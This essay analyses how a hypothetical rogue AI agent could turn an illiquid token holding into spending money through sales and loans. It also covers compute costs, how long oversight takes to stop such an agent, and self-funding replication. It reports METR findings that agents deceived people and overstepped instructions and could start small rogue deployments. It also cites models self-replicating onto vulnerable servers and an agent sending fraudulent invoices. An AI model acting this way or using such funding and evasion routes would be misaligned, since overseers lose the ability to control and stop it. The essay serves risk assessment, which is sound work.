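A careful lender wouldn't lend more than a forced sale of the collateral would raise. Selling the agent's 25 million tokens at once into the $1 million pool would raise at most $961,500, less than 4% of their market value.

Even that is too generous, because the forced sale happens after the price has dropped. At 30 cents, the pool would contain about $548,000, and selling the 25 million tokens would raise about $510,000. A lender that had advanced $5 million would lose about 90% of it, even though the collateral was worth $7.5 million at the market price when the sale began.

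Liquidators probably wouldn't attempt the whole sale anyway. If the pool contains R dollars and the discount is d, a liquidator who resells into the pool breaks even on tokens with a market value of

R·d/(1 − d)

With $1 million in the pool and a 5% discount, a liquidator can sell about $52,600 of tokens at a time, which repays $50,000 of the loan. Clearing a $5 million loan would take a hundred of these trades, and other people would have to refill the pool after each one. Kaiko describes a case on the lending platform Aave in November 2022, when 20 liquidators needed about an hour and more than 300 transactions to close one large loan. The borrower owed CRV, Curve's token, so the liquidators had to buy it. Their buying pushed up the price, and Aave was left 2.6 million CRV short.

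A lender that could take over the agent's tokens and sell them patiently could afford to lend much more. Under the square-root formula, such a sale would lose about 10.5% of the holding's value. A lender that wanted to stay covered even if the price halved could therefore lend about $11.2 million. But this assumes that trading volume wouldn't fall along with the price.

Caccioli and colleagues, who proposed valuing a holding at what an orderly sale would bring, also work out when a debt is too large to repay by selling. They describe the debt in terms of leverage, which is the market value of the asset divided by what would be left after subtracting the debt. A loan-to-value ratio of 67% leaves the borrower with a third of the collateral's value, so the leverage is 3. Selling the whole holding is expected to leave the debt unpaid if

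λ₀ × I > 3/2

where λ₀ is the leverage before the sale and I is the fall in price from selling everything. At a leverage of 3, the limit is a fall of 50%.

The 3/2 comes from the two-thirds in their valuation formula. The condition is equivalent to the loan being larger than p₀·Q·(1 − ⅔I), the amount an orderly sale would bring, so critical leverage is the careful lender's rule in another form. For the agent's tokens, I is 15.8%, so the limit is a leverage of about 9.5, or a loan-to-value ratio of 89%. Dolomite's 67% is below that limit, but that makes the loan safe only if the lender can sell slowly, and liquidators sell quickly.

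Caccioli and colleagues also find that leverage rises when a borrower starts selling. Suppose the agent has a leverage of 3 and sells 1% of its tokens to repay part of its debt. The sale lowers the token's price, and the loss on the other 99% outweighs the repayment, so leverage rises to about 3.07. On a lending platform, one forced sale can therefore trigger another. yyctrader reports in *World Liberty Financial Has Borrowed Millions Against Its Own Token* that this happened in January 2022 to two founders of the crypto project Wonderland, who had borrowed against its TIME token. The token's price fell from $800 to $360 within hours.

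### Michael Egorov's CRV loans

Curve allocated more than 200 million CRV to Egorov, to be released over four years. Kaiko suggests he preferred borrowing against them to selling them because large sales would have lowered the price, anyone could have watched the tokens leave his wallet, and he might have owed tax.

By June 2023, Curve founder Michael Egorov had pledged 277 million CRV on Aave, about 32% of the circulating supply, and borrowed more than $64 million, according to The Block (2023). Later that month, Kaiko counted $60 million borrowed on Aave and another $40 million on three smaller platforms. His collateral on the four platforms was approaching half of the circulating supply.

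It would have been very hard to sell that much CRV. Kaiko found just over $1 million of offers within 2% of the current price on the centralized exchanges it covered. The largest pool, which traded CRV against ether, held about $50 million, presumably about half of it in ether. Selling the Aave collateral, worth nearly $200 million, into that pool would have brought about $22 million under the constant-product formula. This estimate is rough because Curve's pools use a different formula and some buyers would have come from elsewhere. Still, Aave had probably lent Egorov far more than an immediate sale would have recovered, even though the loan was only about 30% of the collateral's market value.

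Egorov kept the loans going by adding collateral whenever the price fell close to the point of liquidation. In March 2023 he deposited $55 million of CRV in a single transaction. Some people suspected he never meant to repay, but Kaiko thought the data suggested he did, because he had protected the position so carefully. An agent that pledged its whole holding on the first day couldn't protect its loans this way, because it would have no tokens left to add.

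Private buyers helped Egorov in August 2023, as one had helped Truth Terminal. They bought 106 million CRV from him for $46 million, about $0.43 each, and he repaid most of his debts, according to Qureshi in *Curve Finance Founder Michael Egorov Suffers Massive Liquidations*. That month Aave approved a freeze on its CRV market, which had been recommended to stop the token from backing new loans. Egorov paid off his remaining Aave debt in September.

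He kept borrowing elsewhere, though. Before the forced sales of June 2024, he had $95.7 million in loans against $141 million of CRV, spread over five platforms, for a loan-to-value ratio of 68% and a leverage of 3.1. By the critical-leverage formula, selling everything would not have repaid the loans if it lowered the price by more than about 48%, though a drop that large is well outside the range in which the formula is reliable. He owed about $50 million of the debt on one Curve platform, where his borrowing had used up the available stablecoins and pushed the interest rate to roughly 120% a year. Interest on that debt came to about $164,000 a day.

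CRV then fell 40% in a week, including more than 20% in 24 hours, and liquidators closed Egorov's loans. He said that his positions had been too large for the market and had left $10 million of debt that the collateral didn't cover. He had already repaid 93% of it. To help repay the debt, he sold 30 million CRV to an investor for $6 million, or $0.20 each, when the market price was around $0.28.

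The $10 million shortfall was only about a tenth of what Egorov had owed, so buyers absorbed more CRV than the market depth of a year earlier would suggest. The shortfall was small partly because he repaid some of the loans himself during the crash, which lenders couldn't expect an agent to do.

Egorov also had a long time to use the money. He was already borrowing from Aave in November 2022, so he had loans of some size for at least 19 months before the forced sales. He owed about $100 million in June 2023 and almost as much a year later, but considerably less in between. Yyctrader recalls onlookers saying that he had "effectively cashed out without selling". That is a little unfair, since he had sold CRV to repay earlier loans and owed a lot of interest, but it is close to what the skeptics say an agent could do. An agent that needed to pay for servers and staff for six months could have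 spent all the money it borrowed long before the lenders took its tokens.

### World Liberty Financial's loan

In April 2026, World Liberty pledged about 5 billion WLFI tokens, around 5% of the supply, and borrowed 10.3 million USDC and 65.4 million USD1, its own stablecoin. Yyctrader valued the collateral at about $460 million, while the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Crypto Markup, Warren Presses SEC to Investigate Trump Family Crypto* (2026) puts it at roughly $440 million. The loan-to-value ratio was therefore about 17%, far lower than Egorov's 68%.

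Some observers thought that lending even 17% of the tokens' market value was far too much. Blockworks' *Thursday Links* compared the loan to a $750,000 mortgage on a $100,000 house and asked why World Liberty would repay it. The comparison implies that the tokens would have sold for only about $10 million. That figure is only illustrative, but nobody could have sold 5 billion WLFI quickly for anything close to $440 million.

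Dolomite's co-founder, Corey Caplan, was also an adviser to World Liberty and its chief technology officer. Dolomite repeatedly raised its cap on WLFI collateral, and The Straits Times reports that within minutes of each increase, World Liberty deposited enough tokens to nearly reach the new limit. An agent with an obscure token and no connections at the platform would probably have to stay under the original cap.

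World Liberty's borrowing nearly emptied the USD1 pool. BlockPort's *World Liberty repays $25M after WLFI token plunge* says that borrowers were using more than 93% of it, and BeInCrypto's *WLFI's Own Treasury Just Drained Its Stablecoin Pool Dry* reports that at one point nothing was left and borrowing cost 30% a year. Ordinary depositors couldn't withdraw their money. World Liberty couldn't have borrowed much more USD1 until someone added to the pool, however valuable its collateral looked.

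However, World Liberty borrowed $75.7 million in about a week. Based on The Block's figures, WLFI traded about $30 million a day just before its crash in November. At that volume, a seller limited to 10% of trading would have needed about 25 days to raise as much, even if the price held. Borrowing can therefore let an agent spend faster than selling would, provided the lending pool has enough cash.

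WLFI fell nearly 15% after CoinDesk reported World Liberty's loan (Kubinec, 2026, *Trump-backed World Liberty Financial tokens hit all-time low on reports of insider*). Traders could see that a forced sale might put 5 billion tokens on the market, and some suspected that World Liberty was using the loan to get rid of its tokens. An agent that borrows against tokens in a public wallet may frighten buyers almost as much as one that sells them.

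The Block's *World Liberty defends borrowing position on Dolomite, dismisses liquidation concerns as 'FUD'* (2026) reports that World Liberty insisted it was "nowhere near liquidation" and could always add collateral. World Liberty repaid $15 million on April 7 and $10 million on April 10. White, in *Issue 104*, notes that it also created $38.5 million of new USD1 over five days, alongside the repayments. She worries that a borrower that issues the currency it owes can appear to reduce its debt while the platform's depositors carry the same risk. An agent that owes USDC can't do this because it can't issue USDC.

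### The rescue and the repayment

By November 27, 2026, the borrowing wallet owed $42.2 million against 3 billion WLFI and faced a forced sale if the price fell below about $0.021. World Liberty sold roughly $20 million of ether, paid off $10.7 million of the debt and pledged another 990 million WLFI, which lowered the threshold to about $0.0118. Hours later, heavy selling on the exchange Binance pushed WLFI from $0.0345 to $0.0211 in 15 minutes, and then to $0.0158. World Liberty probably avoided a forced sale that night only because it had ether to sell. An agent whose whole wealth is one token would have nothing else to sell.

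World Liberty avoided the default some people had predicted and repaid the rest of its WLFI-backed debt by December 1, according to The Block's *World Liberty Financial clears remaining Dolomite loan debt as WLFI token rebounds* (2026). It withdrew all its WLFI from Dolomite and said it had no plans to use the token as collateral again. Its one remaining loan is $7.43 million of USD1, backed by $9.02 million of USDC.

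Repaying may have been a bad deal, though. CryptoPotato's *World Liberty Pays Off WLFI-Backed Debt on Dolomite as Token Rebounds* (2026) values the 4.99 billion WLFI that World Liberty got back at about $70.4 million, but it couldn't have sold the tokens for that much. It had originally borrowed $75.7 million, so ignoring interest, it would have been better off keeping all the borrowed money and letting the lenders take the tokens. World Liberty had reasons to repay that a dangerous agent would lack. It wanted people to keep trusting USD1, and it was trying to open a national trust bank.

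The size of the loan also overstates how much World Liberty got from other people, because it was lending to the same pool it borrowed from. According to a CoinDesk analysis of blockchain records, reported in Financial Watch's *World Liberty Financial Cuts $112 Million Debt With Pool Deposits* (2026), the company's main wallet accounted for 54% of the pool's deposits just before one borrowing of 45.4 million USD1. In November, World Liberty canceled more than $112 million of debt by setting it against its own deposits. At several points it owed more USD1 than it had deposited, so some of the money came from others. Protos' *Trump-founded World Liberty dumps ETH to protect circular loan* estimates that it paid $10.4 million in interest and earned $6.1 million.

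The other lenders did worse. On November 30, two accounts still had 91.4 million USD1 in the pool, and fewer than 2 USD1 were available to withdraw. *State of WLFI*, a newsletter critical of the company, described lenders who were still waiting on December 3 (WLFireside, 2026). Even without defaulting, a large borrower can leave depositors unable to withdraw their money, which should make them more wary of the next large borrower.

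A related loan shows that collateral may not be sold even when a loan is open to liquidation. AI Financial is a listed company with close ties to World Liberty (despite its name, it is not an AI agent). White (2026), in *Another Trump-linked crypto company is struggling after deals with World Liberty Financial*, reports that AI Financial handed nearly all its tokens to a firm owned by a World Liberty executive, and that the firm borrowed against them on Dolomite. About $31 million was outstanding on December 1, according to The Block. Protos says the loan was open to liquidation during the crash, but liquidators had little reason to want the collateral, which was a receipt for WLFI. Dolomite instead raised its limits over the weekend, which let the borrower pledge billions more tokens as the price collapsed.

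### Borrowing more than a sale would bring

At the ratios Egorov and World Liberty obtained, the agent could borrow between $4 million and $17 million against its $25 million holding.

| Loan | Market value of collateral | Amount borrowed | Loan-to-value ratio | Leverage | Same ratio applied to $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov on Aave, June 2023 | Nearly $200 million | $60 million | 30% | 1.4 | $7.5 million |
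| Egorov on all platforms, June 2024 | $141 million | $95.7 million | 68% | 3.1 | $17.0 million |
| World Liberty, April 2026 | About $450 million | $75.7 million | 17% | 1.2 | $4.2 million |

All of these are much more than the $0.96 million from selling everything into the pool, but less than the $22.4 million from an orderly sale at a steady price. If the price fell 1% a day, a loan on Egorov's 2024 terms would raise more than the 250-day sale, though not more than the 25-day one, and it would provide all the money at the start.

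Borrowing is therefore most useful to an agent whose token has a high quoted price but few buyers, or one that needs a large sum within days. But lenders have even more reason to refuse in these cases. CRV and WLFI both traded on large exchanges, and WLFI also had an insider at the lender, but most obscure memecoins probably have no platform willing to lend millions of dollars against them. An agent can't count on finding a careless lender, and each large loss gives platforms a reason to tighten their limits, as Aave did with CRV.

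If the agent does find a lender, it has little reason to repay once the tokens would sell for less than the debt. On an automated platform, the lender's main protection is the collateral. To recover the rest, the lender has to identify the borrower and persuade a court to act. The case of the crypto trading platform Mango Markets suggests that this can be slow and uncertain.

In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in crypto out of Mango Markets, much of it other users' deposits, by borrowing against collateral that turned out to be worth far less than the debt. He returned about $67 million under a deal with the platform's token holders. Federal agents arrested him that December, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025, a judge overturned the convictions, finding that prosecutors had brought the two commodities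 charges in the wrong district and hadn't proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to Mango Markets, as the wire fraud charge required.

The ruling doesn't make such a default legal, and Eisenberg spent much of that time in custody. But he was easy to find because he had publicly named himself as the trader within days. An agent would have no reason to identify itself, and it could spend the money while investigators were still working out who controlled the wallet.

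## How much spending a dangerous AI agent would need

The agent could raise anything from about $1 million to more than $20 million from its $25 million in tokens, depending on how it sells or pledges them. Whether $1 million is enough to make it dangerous depends on what it wants to buy. Almost any sale would pay to keep one copy of the agent running, but a large cluster of AI chips would use up the full $25 million within weeks.

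### Prices for agents, people and chips

Most of the cost of running an agent comes from the AI model it uses. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes an agent that worked for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, or about $137 a day. The agent was taking MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The daily cost was similar in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), where seven agents trying to make money used about $2,800 of model time in 72 hours, or $133 each per day.

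A busy agent may cost more to run, since most of the seven chose to sleep for most of the test. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent lost $447 in 24 hours. Its cash balance fell by only about $100, so the rest was presumably the cost of running it. Cheaper models reduce that cost a lot. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of about $1 an hour for one such model in some setups.

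The usual yardstick for chips is the H100, an Nvidia processor that many AI companies rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a price index for one-year rentals and reported a 40% rise. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, an item from a financial news feed, appears to describe the same rise and gives the new price as about $2.35 an hour.

An agent with no legal identity might not get a one-year contract. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists on-demand H100 prices from $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. Narahari wrote it for Akash, which sells computing time. The table uses $2.35 and $3.39 as its low and high chip prices.

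| What the agent pays for | Cost per day | Cost per year | How long $25 million would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, always running | $24 to $137 | $8,800 to $50,000 | 500 years or more |
| 1,000 agents | $24,000 to $137,000 | $8.8 million to $50 million | 6 months to 3 years |
| 100 people at $50 an hour | $28,500 | $10.4 million | 2.4 years |
| 10,000 H100 chips | $564,000 to $814,000 | $206 million to $297 million | 31 to 44 days |
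| Everything a leading AI developer buys | About $68 million | About $25 billion | 9 hours |

The last row is the roughest estimate. It uses Anthropic's annualized revenue in place of its spending, on the assumption that a developer growing this fast spends about what it earns. SemiAnalysis put that revenue at over $25 billion in early 2026. Revenue had nearly tripled in a quarter, so the figure will already be too low.

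The hourly wage is also an assumption, and the estimate is for full-time work all year. But many jobs an agent might need a person for, such as signing for a delivery or opening an account, would take a few hours and cost a few hundred dollars.

Some work may be cheaper to buy from people than from agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measured how much one can spend on an agent before hiring a person becomes better value. On NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model faster, the limit for individual models was in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated the total human effort behind the contest's progress at $250,000. An agent that wanted to improve its own design might therefore do better to hire researchers than to run more copies of itself. But newer models have since replaced the ones METR tested,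 and this limit could rise quickly.

The agent prices in the table also assume that the agent buys access to a model from a company, which could cut it off. An agent that ran its own copy of a large model would typically need a server with eight H100s, which costs $451 a day at $2.35 per chip-hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for chips reserved in advance as $5.97 per chip-hour, or $1,146 a day for the server. One server can run many agents at once, so this is a minimum bill that doesn't rise with each extra agent.

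### When illiquidity hardly matters

The agent's worst option, selling everything into the pool at once, raises $961,500. That would keep one agent running for 19 years at $137 a day, or pay for the eight-chip server at Amazon's price for more than two years. In the 250-day sale where the price falls 1% a day, the agent collects $8,000 on the last day, which is still enough to run 58 agents for that day. If a dangerous agent's only goal is to stay running, the gap between the market value of its tokens and the amount it can spend offers almost no protection.

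The gap also disappears if the agent holds something other than an obscure token. An agent that earns dollars or USDC can spend them at face value, although a bank or Circle can freeze them. Bitcoin's price moves, but its market is far larger than $25 million. Suppose it trades $20 billion a day and typically moves 2.5% a day. With the Y of 0.9 from the MtGox data, the square-root formula gives an average loss of about 0.05% on a $25 million sale, or $13,000. Selling the same amount of the agent's own token would lose about $2.6 million.

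How much illiquidity limits an agent depends heavily on which assets it holds, and those can change. An agent that slowly swaps its token for bitcoin pays the price impact once and can then make large purchases as fast as it likes.

### Computing power without a bill

An agent that can use chips without paying for them needs no tokens. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines this possibility for the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, often on unreleased models. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, researchers assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

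METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

"Motive" here means only the aim of finishing a task or appearing to finish it, which extra computing power helps with. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions for this purpose. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, which is what the agent in the opening example would be doing.

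METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor central. The assessment is still the best public evidence on the question, because the researchers had access to each company's most capable internal model. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so a finding from March 2026 may already understate the risk.

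Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article about who would pay a runaway AI's bills, describes a Palisade Research experiment from May 2026 in which models installed working copies of themselves on deliberately vulnerable servers. It also reports that Anthropic ran a smaller model without a data center, on 15 cheap Android TV devices, though the model was slow and people had connected the devices for the experiment.

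The size and liquidity of an agent's token holding matter little if it can steal computing power. It is then limited by the security of other people's computers. But the owner can take back stolen computing power at any moment, and the agent can't use it to pay a person's wages.

### Large purchases in a hurry

Illiquidity matters most when the agent needs a lot of money soon and owns only one thinly traded token. Suppose it wants 10,000 H100s for a week. Amazon requires prepayment for reserved capacity, so at $5.97 per chip-hour the agent would need $10 million before the week began.

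If the agent sells all its tokens into the pool at once, it can afford about 16 hours. If its sales instead made up 10% of all trading, it would raise $1 million a day at a steady price. It could then pay the full bill, which is slightly more than $10 million, after about ten days, or slightly longer if its own selling lowered the price. At 1% of trading, it would need 100 days. If the price also fell 1% a day, the slower sale would never raise enough, because its total can't exceed $10 million. A loan on the terms Michael Egorov had in 2024 would raise $17 million at once, but the owner of an obscure memecoin is unlikely to find one.

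Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $51 million even at $2.35 an hour each, twice what the agent's tokens are worth on paper. The agent couldn't afford this even if it could sell every token at full price. Illiquidity therefore matters only for purchases that the agent could afford on paper but couldn't fund in time by selling tokens, which are bills of roughly $1 million to $25 million due within days or weeks. An agent with $2.5 billion of tokens in a similarly thin market would face the same problem with much larger purchases, including the 90-day rental.

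Money alone may not get an agent the computing power it needs. Rallies reports that existing customers were holding on to their H100s, which left few for newcomers, and that waits for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips lasted months. Sellers of large clusters also tend to want to know who their customers are. According to Playtech, the UK's AI Security Institute found in early tests that models could start up cloud servers but struggled with identity checks and with keeping an installation stable.

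### What a delay is worth

A limit on how fast the agent can spend gives other people time to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that each week there is a 5% chance that someone works out what the agent is doing and freezes its wallet or shuts down its servers. A 25-day sale then has an 83% chance of finishing, while a 250-day sale has a 16% chance. At a steady price of $1, an agent that sells 100,000 tokens a day would collect $11.5 million on average, less than half of the $25 million it would get if no one stopped it.

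In this calculation, the risk of being stopped reduces the agent's average proceeds as much as a price that falls 0.73% a day. This gives the agent a reason to sell faster, despite the larger price impact. But if nobody is looking, the weekly chance of being stopped is zero and the delay only postpones whatever the agent was going to do. Stopping the agent also doesn't recover money it has already spent, which may be $10 million by day 100.

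Officials have started paying attention to rogue AI agents. In September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". One witness, METR's president, said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that it is critical for policymakers to have factual information about what AI systems have done. But holding a hearing is much less than having a team that monitors wallets and has the power to act on what it sees.

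Public activity can also continue for a long time before anyone stops it. The Swedish article *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, published by Dagens PS, cites a Reuters report on researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki as a noticeboard since May and had made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't been able to review.

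METR's finding that a company could shut down a rogue deployment applies to agents running on the company's own chips, where it controls the machines and keeps the records. If an agent rents servers elsewhere and pays from its own wallet, someone has to find the servers and persuade their owner to act. That could easily take longer than 25 days, and the faster sale would then be over before the response began.

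Delay could either raise or lower what the money buys. Because H100 prices rose, $100,000 a day rented about 2,480 chips in October 2025 but about 1,770 the following spring. An agent that spent those months selling tokens to pay for chips would have lost more than a quarter of its buying power. But Qu and colleagues report that the cost of running models is dropping rapidly, so an agent that mainly wants to run more copies might gain by waiting.

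### Whether a small start can grow

The main argument against relying on delay is that an agent can grow its funds by spending a little on something profitable and reinvesting the income, instead of saving up for a large purchase. If this works, limiting its early spending matters much less than the table suggests.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR described AI agents that earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. It estimated that such agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. It suggested the agents could buy gaming chips from ordinary shops, and thought these chips made up about 10% of the capacity for running AI models at the time. Renting 10,000 H100 chips would cost $206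 million a year at 2026 prices.

METR found no decisive barrier to this kind of growth, but its researchers disagreed about whether the agents would reach a large scale. METR used the 5% figure to illustrate what success would be worth, and had no data showing that agents could achieve it.

Qu and colleagues give two conditions for growth. An agent's expected income must at least cover its costs, including model time, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. New copies must also start up faster than other people shut old ones down. Together these suggest a simple formula for the weekly growth of a group of agents:

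growth = (E − C)/K − δ

Here E is what one agent earns in a week, C is what it costs to run, K is the cost of launching another one, and δ is the share of agents that others shut down each week.

Qu and colleagues cite, as one of the more encouraging cases, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, it would cost $168 a week to run, leaving a profit of $32. If launching a copy also costs $168 and nobody interferes, the group grows by 19% a week, and one agent becomes 1,000 in about 40 weeks. If people shut down 20% of the agents each week, the group shrinks. If running an agent instead costs $137 a day, each one loses about $760 a week and the group doesn't grow even without shutdowns.

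That example probably also overstates how far the income would scale. A thousand such agents would publish 2 million posts a week, and it's hard to believe each post would still earn 10 cents.

The compounding argument depends on whether agents can make a profit. If E is well above C, the $961,500 from the worst possible sale could launch more than 5,700 copies at $168 each, and illiquidity would hardly slow the agent down. If E is below C, the agent's tokens only cover its losses, and running more copies spends them faster.

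Tests so far suggest that AI agents mostly can't earn money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, and none earned anything. GPT-5.6 Sol ran a phone app business for 24 hours and brought in no new revenue, though the app went from 61 users to 66.

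Longer experiments look only slightly better. On iLands, a platform where agents have to pay for their own computing, 173 agents had gone dormant by September 2026 after running out of money, according to Dagens PS. That is a tiny share of the more than 89,000 agents the company says it had in early October, but the others may not have used up their starting money yet. One agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. By September 29 it had earned nothing and could afford five more days. Another had spent two weeks trying to make its first $20.

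The only success in this group is small and self-reported. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports a developer's claim that an agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Neon created about 40 helper agents, entered online contests and won around $5 in 30 hours. That is about $4 a day, while even a very cheap agent costs $24 a day to run.

Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, an agent that starts with a crypto wallet, pays its own bills and can use any profit to fund a copy of itself. The article gives no figures for Automaton's earnings.

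Forecasts of rapid growth have done badly too. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), published in May 2025, is an alternative to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. It describes about 100,000 rogue AIs running by November 2026, 70% of them focused on making money. They start in mid-2026, after someone releases a capable enough model for anyone to download. Neither METR's findings from that spring nor the earning tests suggest that anything close to this has happened.

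These results are a reason to doubt compounding today, but they are weak evidence about next year. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that real-world tests use small samples and often need people to step in. Most of the earning tests lasted a few days, while a human founder might need months to make a first sale. They also used models that developers replace every few months. In the formula, small changes in income, up or down, can change the growth rate a lot. In the blog example, a 20% increase in income, from $200 to $240 a week, would more than double the growth rate.

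The tests also provide little evidence about crime, which was the source of income in METR's 2024 example. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had never done. The company voided all of them immediately, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.
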